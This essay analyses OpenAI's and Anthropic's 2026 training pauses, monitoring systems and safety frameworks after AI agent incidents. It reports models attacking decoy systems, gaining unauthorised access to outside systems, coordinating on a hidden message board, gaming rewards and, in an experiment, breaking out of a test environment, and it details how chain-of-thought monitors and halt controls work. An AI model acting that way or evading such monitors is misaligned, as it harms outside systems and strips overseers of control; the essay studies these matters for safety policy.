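On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments to check the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. Forlini called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development because of safety concerns.

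OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. But its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) ties the two-week pause to the incident, which fits the order of events better. It also reports that OpenAI ended the longer hold on 28 August, restarting the large run ten days after announcing the hold but keeping back some smaller experimental runs. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

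OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the first warning, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. It warned other users that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also acknowledged that the limits would hinder some defenders who wanted to fix flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

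These limits delayed income from a product that OpenAI badly wanted to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was counting on income from defensive cybersecurity and had made these sales one of its new revenue chief's top priorities. The limits may also have been good advertising, since a company's worry that its security tool is too powerful suggests to buyers that the tool works well.

### How safe Astra was at launch

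OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra partly on a test it built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Staff set up decoy systems and watched whether a model would attack them instead of solving its assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never attacked them.

The improvement is probably real, but the test mainly shows that Astra will not repeat the last accident. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of attempts. Even zero failures in 100 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%, which is high for a model that performs millions of tasks. A capable model might also recognise the test.

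Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Filters outside the model should catch some of the rest. These measures did not remove the danger, and OpenAI's stated standard was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, but wanted ways of checking alignment that did not depend only on the chain of thought. OpenAI released Astra before it had these additional checks.

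### What the extra monitoring costs

The new monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

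OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, which is what a model uses to generate its text and actions. People could easily mistake this for 20% of all OpenAI's compute, just as they misread the 20% that the company promised Superalignment in 2023. The actual share depends on how much work the monitors cover, which OpenAI did not disclose, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored work used a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would add 2% to the total, and if it used half, 10%.

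Even the lower figure would be a serious expense for a company of OpenAI's size. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers. The investigation of the break-in was much cheaper. Experts told Forlini that its compute probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

Monitoring also has much more secure access to compute than Superalignment had, because Superalignment relied on a pledge, while executives cannot simply refuse compute for monitoring. Researchers who want to train a strong model with tools must now run the monitors as well, so the compute for monitoring grows with the training it covers, and nobody has to argue for it.

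The monitors protect the outside world from models that OpenAI has already built, but they would do little for the long-horizon problem of how to align a far more capable one. OpenAI wrote that it was continuing "to invest aggressively" in alignment research but gave no figure. It did move safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments first, which helped those researchers restart sooner than others.

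### Anthropic's reasons for not pausing, and its pauses

In mid-August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a new risk report in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, and argued that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. When OpenAI announced a pause four days later, Axios wrote that the two companies had swapped their usual roles.

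At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company too had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some tests of hacking ability, after its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic had reported those incidents on 30 July, so the pauses were probably under way while it was arguing that it did not need to stop. OpenAI still went further in one respect, because it held back its largest planned run and not only particular environments.

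Anthropic's record earlier that year is more impressive. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff had been creating them faster than anyone could vet them. The review flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults such as rewards that a model could win by cheating.

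That same month Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming. Anthropic did this before the public incidents of July, in response to warnings that only insiders could see. Levinthal and March would expect an organisation to overlook such warnings, as BP did at Texas City. Halting feature work for weeks on this basis was a real sacrifice for safety.

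To test whether the freeze had prevented something worse, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's commercial models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much the spring clean-up achieved, because it concentrated the bad environments far more than ordinary training would.

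Anthropic's argument that it needed no pause held only if the safeguards worked as the report described, and some had not. Human reviewers had dismissed real faults in training environments as false alarms. The spring security effort had missed outside evaluations, where the July incidents happened. The same August report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these gaps, but it should also have less confidence in its argument against a pause because of them.

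The risk report also described Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic sold. The company had no plans to release it but was using it heavily for coding and for generating data. Keeping a model off the market gives up revenue without slowing the lab's research, and can speed up that research if only the lab's staff have the model. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to the pace of capability research.

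### Rules that loosen when rivals move

Both companies had written rules for situations like this one. In 2023 Anthropic became the first lab to publish a safety framework, in which it committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's.

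| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research |
| At the highest threshold | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety, but will not promise to do so alone |
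| If rivals are less careful | May lower its safeguards, on three conditions | Promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | Chief executive and a designated officer; the board and the trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattack, which helps explain why the two labs behaved differently in August. Astra's hacking abilities triggered a rule at OpenAI, but the same abilities in an Anthropic model would have triggered no cyberattack rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the omission odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought the company had to deal with them in practice.

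OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and only the first two follow this rule. Neither can cite the other to justify dropping below it, so the rule prevents a race between the two. But both can cite the third lab to lower their safeguards to just above 3, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone unless the condition about overall risk stops them. That condition will be hard to apply, because one more unsafe model always seems to add little risk when another is already on sale.

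In ordinary decisions, OpenAI's safety group may also consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to disclose that part of the judgment publicly.

Under Anthropic's looser rule, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Because several labs release comparable models within months of each other, Anthropic will seldom have such a lead, so the promise applies mainly when a delay would do little harm to its competitive position.

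A further commitment applies when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are following strong safety practices. In June 2026 the company also supported a general pause, provided that several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to stop alone, and it did stop some work alone that summer. But because such a pause is optional, safety staff have no commitment to cite when managers would rather continue.

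OpenAI's framework was not a contract, but it required the company to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra reached it first, and OpenAI had still not released the update on 18 August. The company continued the work that met its strengthened controls and paused the rest, so it was deciding what the Critical standard should be when it already had a model that needed one. OpenAI probably followed the purpose of its rule, but nobody could check whether it had followed the wording, because the standard did not exist when the rule began to apply.

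Mowshowitz takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects labs to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, and to take precautions when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed one. He thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but he wants them to honour their thresholds even when it seems pointless, because a company in a hurry will always find reasons for an exception. That seems right, since a threshold that a lab can override when it thinks best protects the public only as well as the lab's judgment does.

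Thresholds also depend on tests that can detect changes. Anthropic reported less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements. If a lab's tests stop detecting improvements while its models are still improving, the lab can cross a threshold without realizing it.

### A temporary swing or a lasting change

Theories of learning from feedback predict much of what happened at OpenAI. The company had defined a Critical level of hacking ability years before it had a model that might reach that level, but had not specified the safeguards such a model would need. Its agents had used a hidden message board for months. Within weeks of a break-in known across the industry, OpenAI committed engineers, compute and time to changes it could have made earlier.

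In its response, OpenAI lost two weeks of training on the models it was about to sell, delayed its largest run and took on a permanent monitoring expense. It did so while preparing to sell shares to the public and believing that its closest rival was carrying on. Under the race model, a lab in that position would be expected to cut its precautions. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so some of its effects had yet to appear.

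Former OpenAI director Helen Toner considered the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving a lab as long as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards. Steven Adler was more guarded, telling Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. Gizmodo was harsher, suggesting that calls for industry-wide rules let the labs pose as champions of safety without taking much initiative themselves, though the labs' actual pauses partly rebut that criticism.

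OpenAI was still adding safeguards in November. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models in environments without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has gone online. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their findings and ask them to delay publication.

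Four months is too short to settle the matter, since the drug companies that swung between safety and innovation did so over years. The controls will be under the most strain when a launch is close and no recent accident is on people's minds. A growing list of exemptions from monitoring would be an early sign of decline. OpenAI could make this visible by publishing the share of its compute that the monitors cover alongside the 20% figure, which would mean less if that share fell while its models grew stronger.

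The revised framework will be another indication of whether the change will last. A lasting change would include a Critical standard for each danger, written before a model reaches it, and a named body outside the research organisation to decide when a model has met it. A revision that mostly described what OpenAI did with Astra would only document its response to one emergency.

The strongest evidence that a lab puts safety ahead of launch dates would be a pause that no accident prompted. Anthropic's April freeze comes closest, though the company announced it only after its July incidents, and the freeze concerned faults that also made its models worse at their jobs. OpenAI may soon face a harder test because of its own priorities. Its framework sets a Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, which a model would cross by working as a superhuman research scientist or by sustaining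 progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The automated researcher that Pachocki wants to build could well cross that threshold. OpenAI could limit the danger from Astra by restricting what customers were allowed to do, but that would help less with an automated researcher because OpenAI would be its main user.
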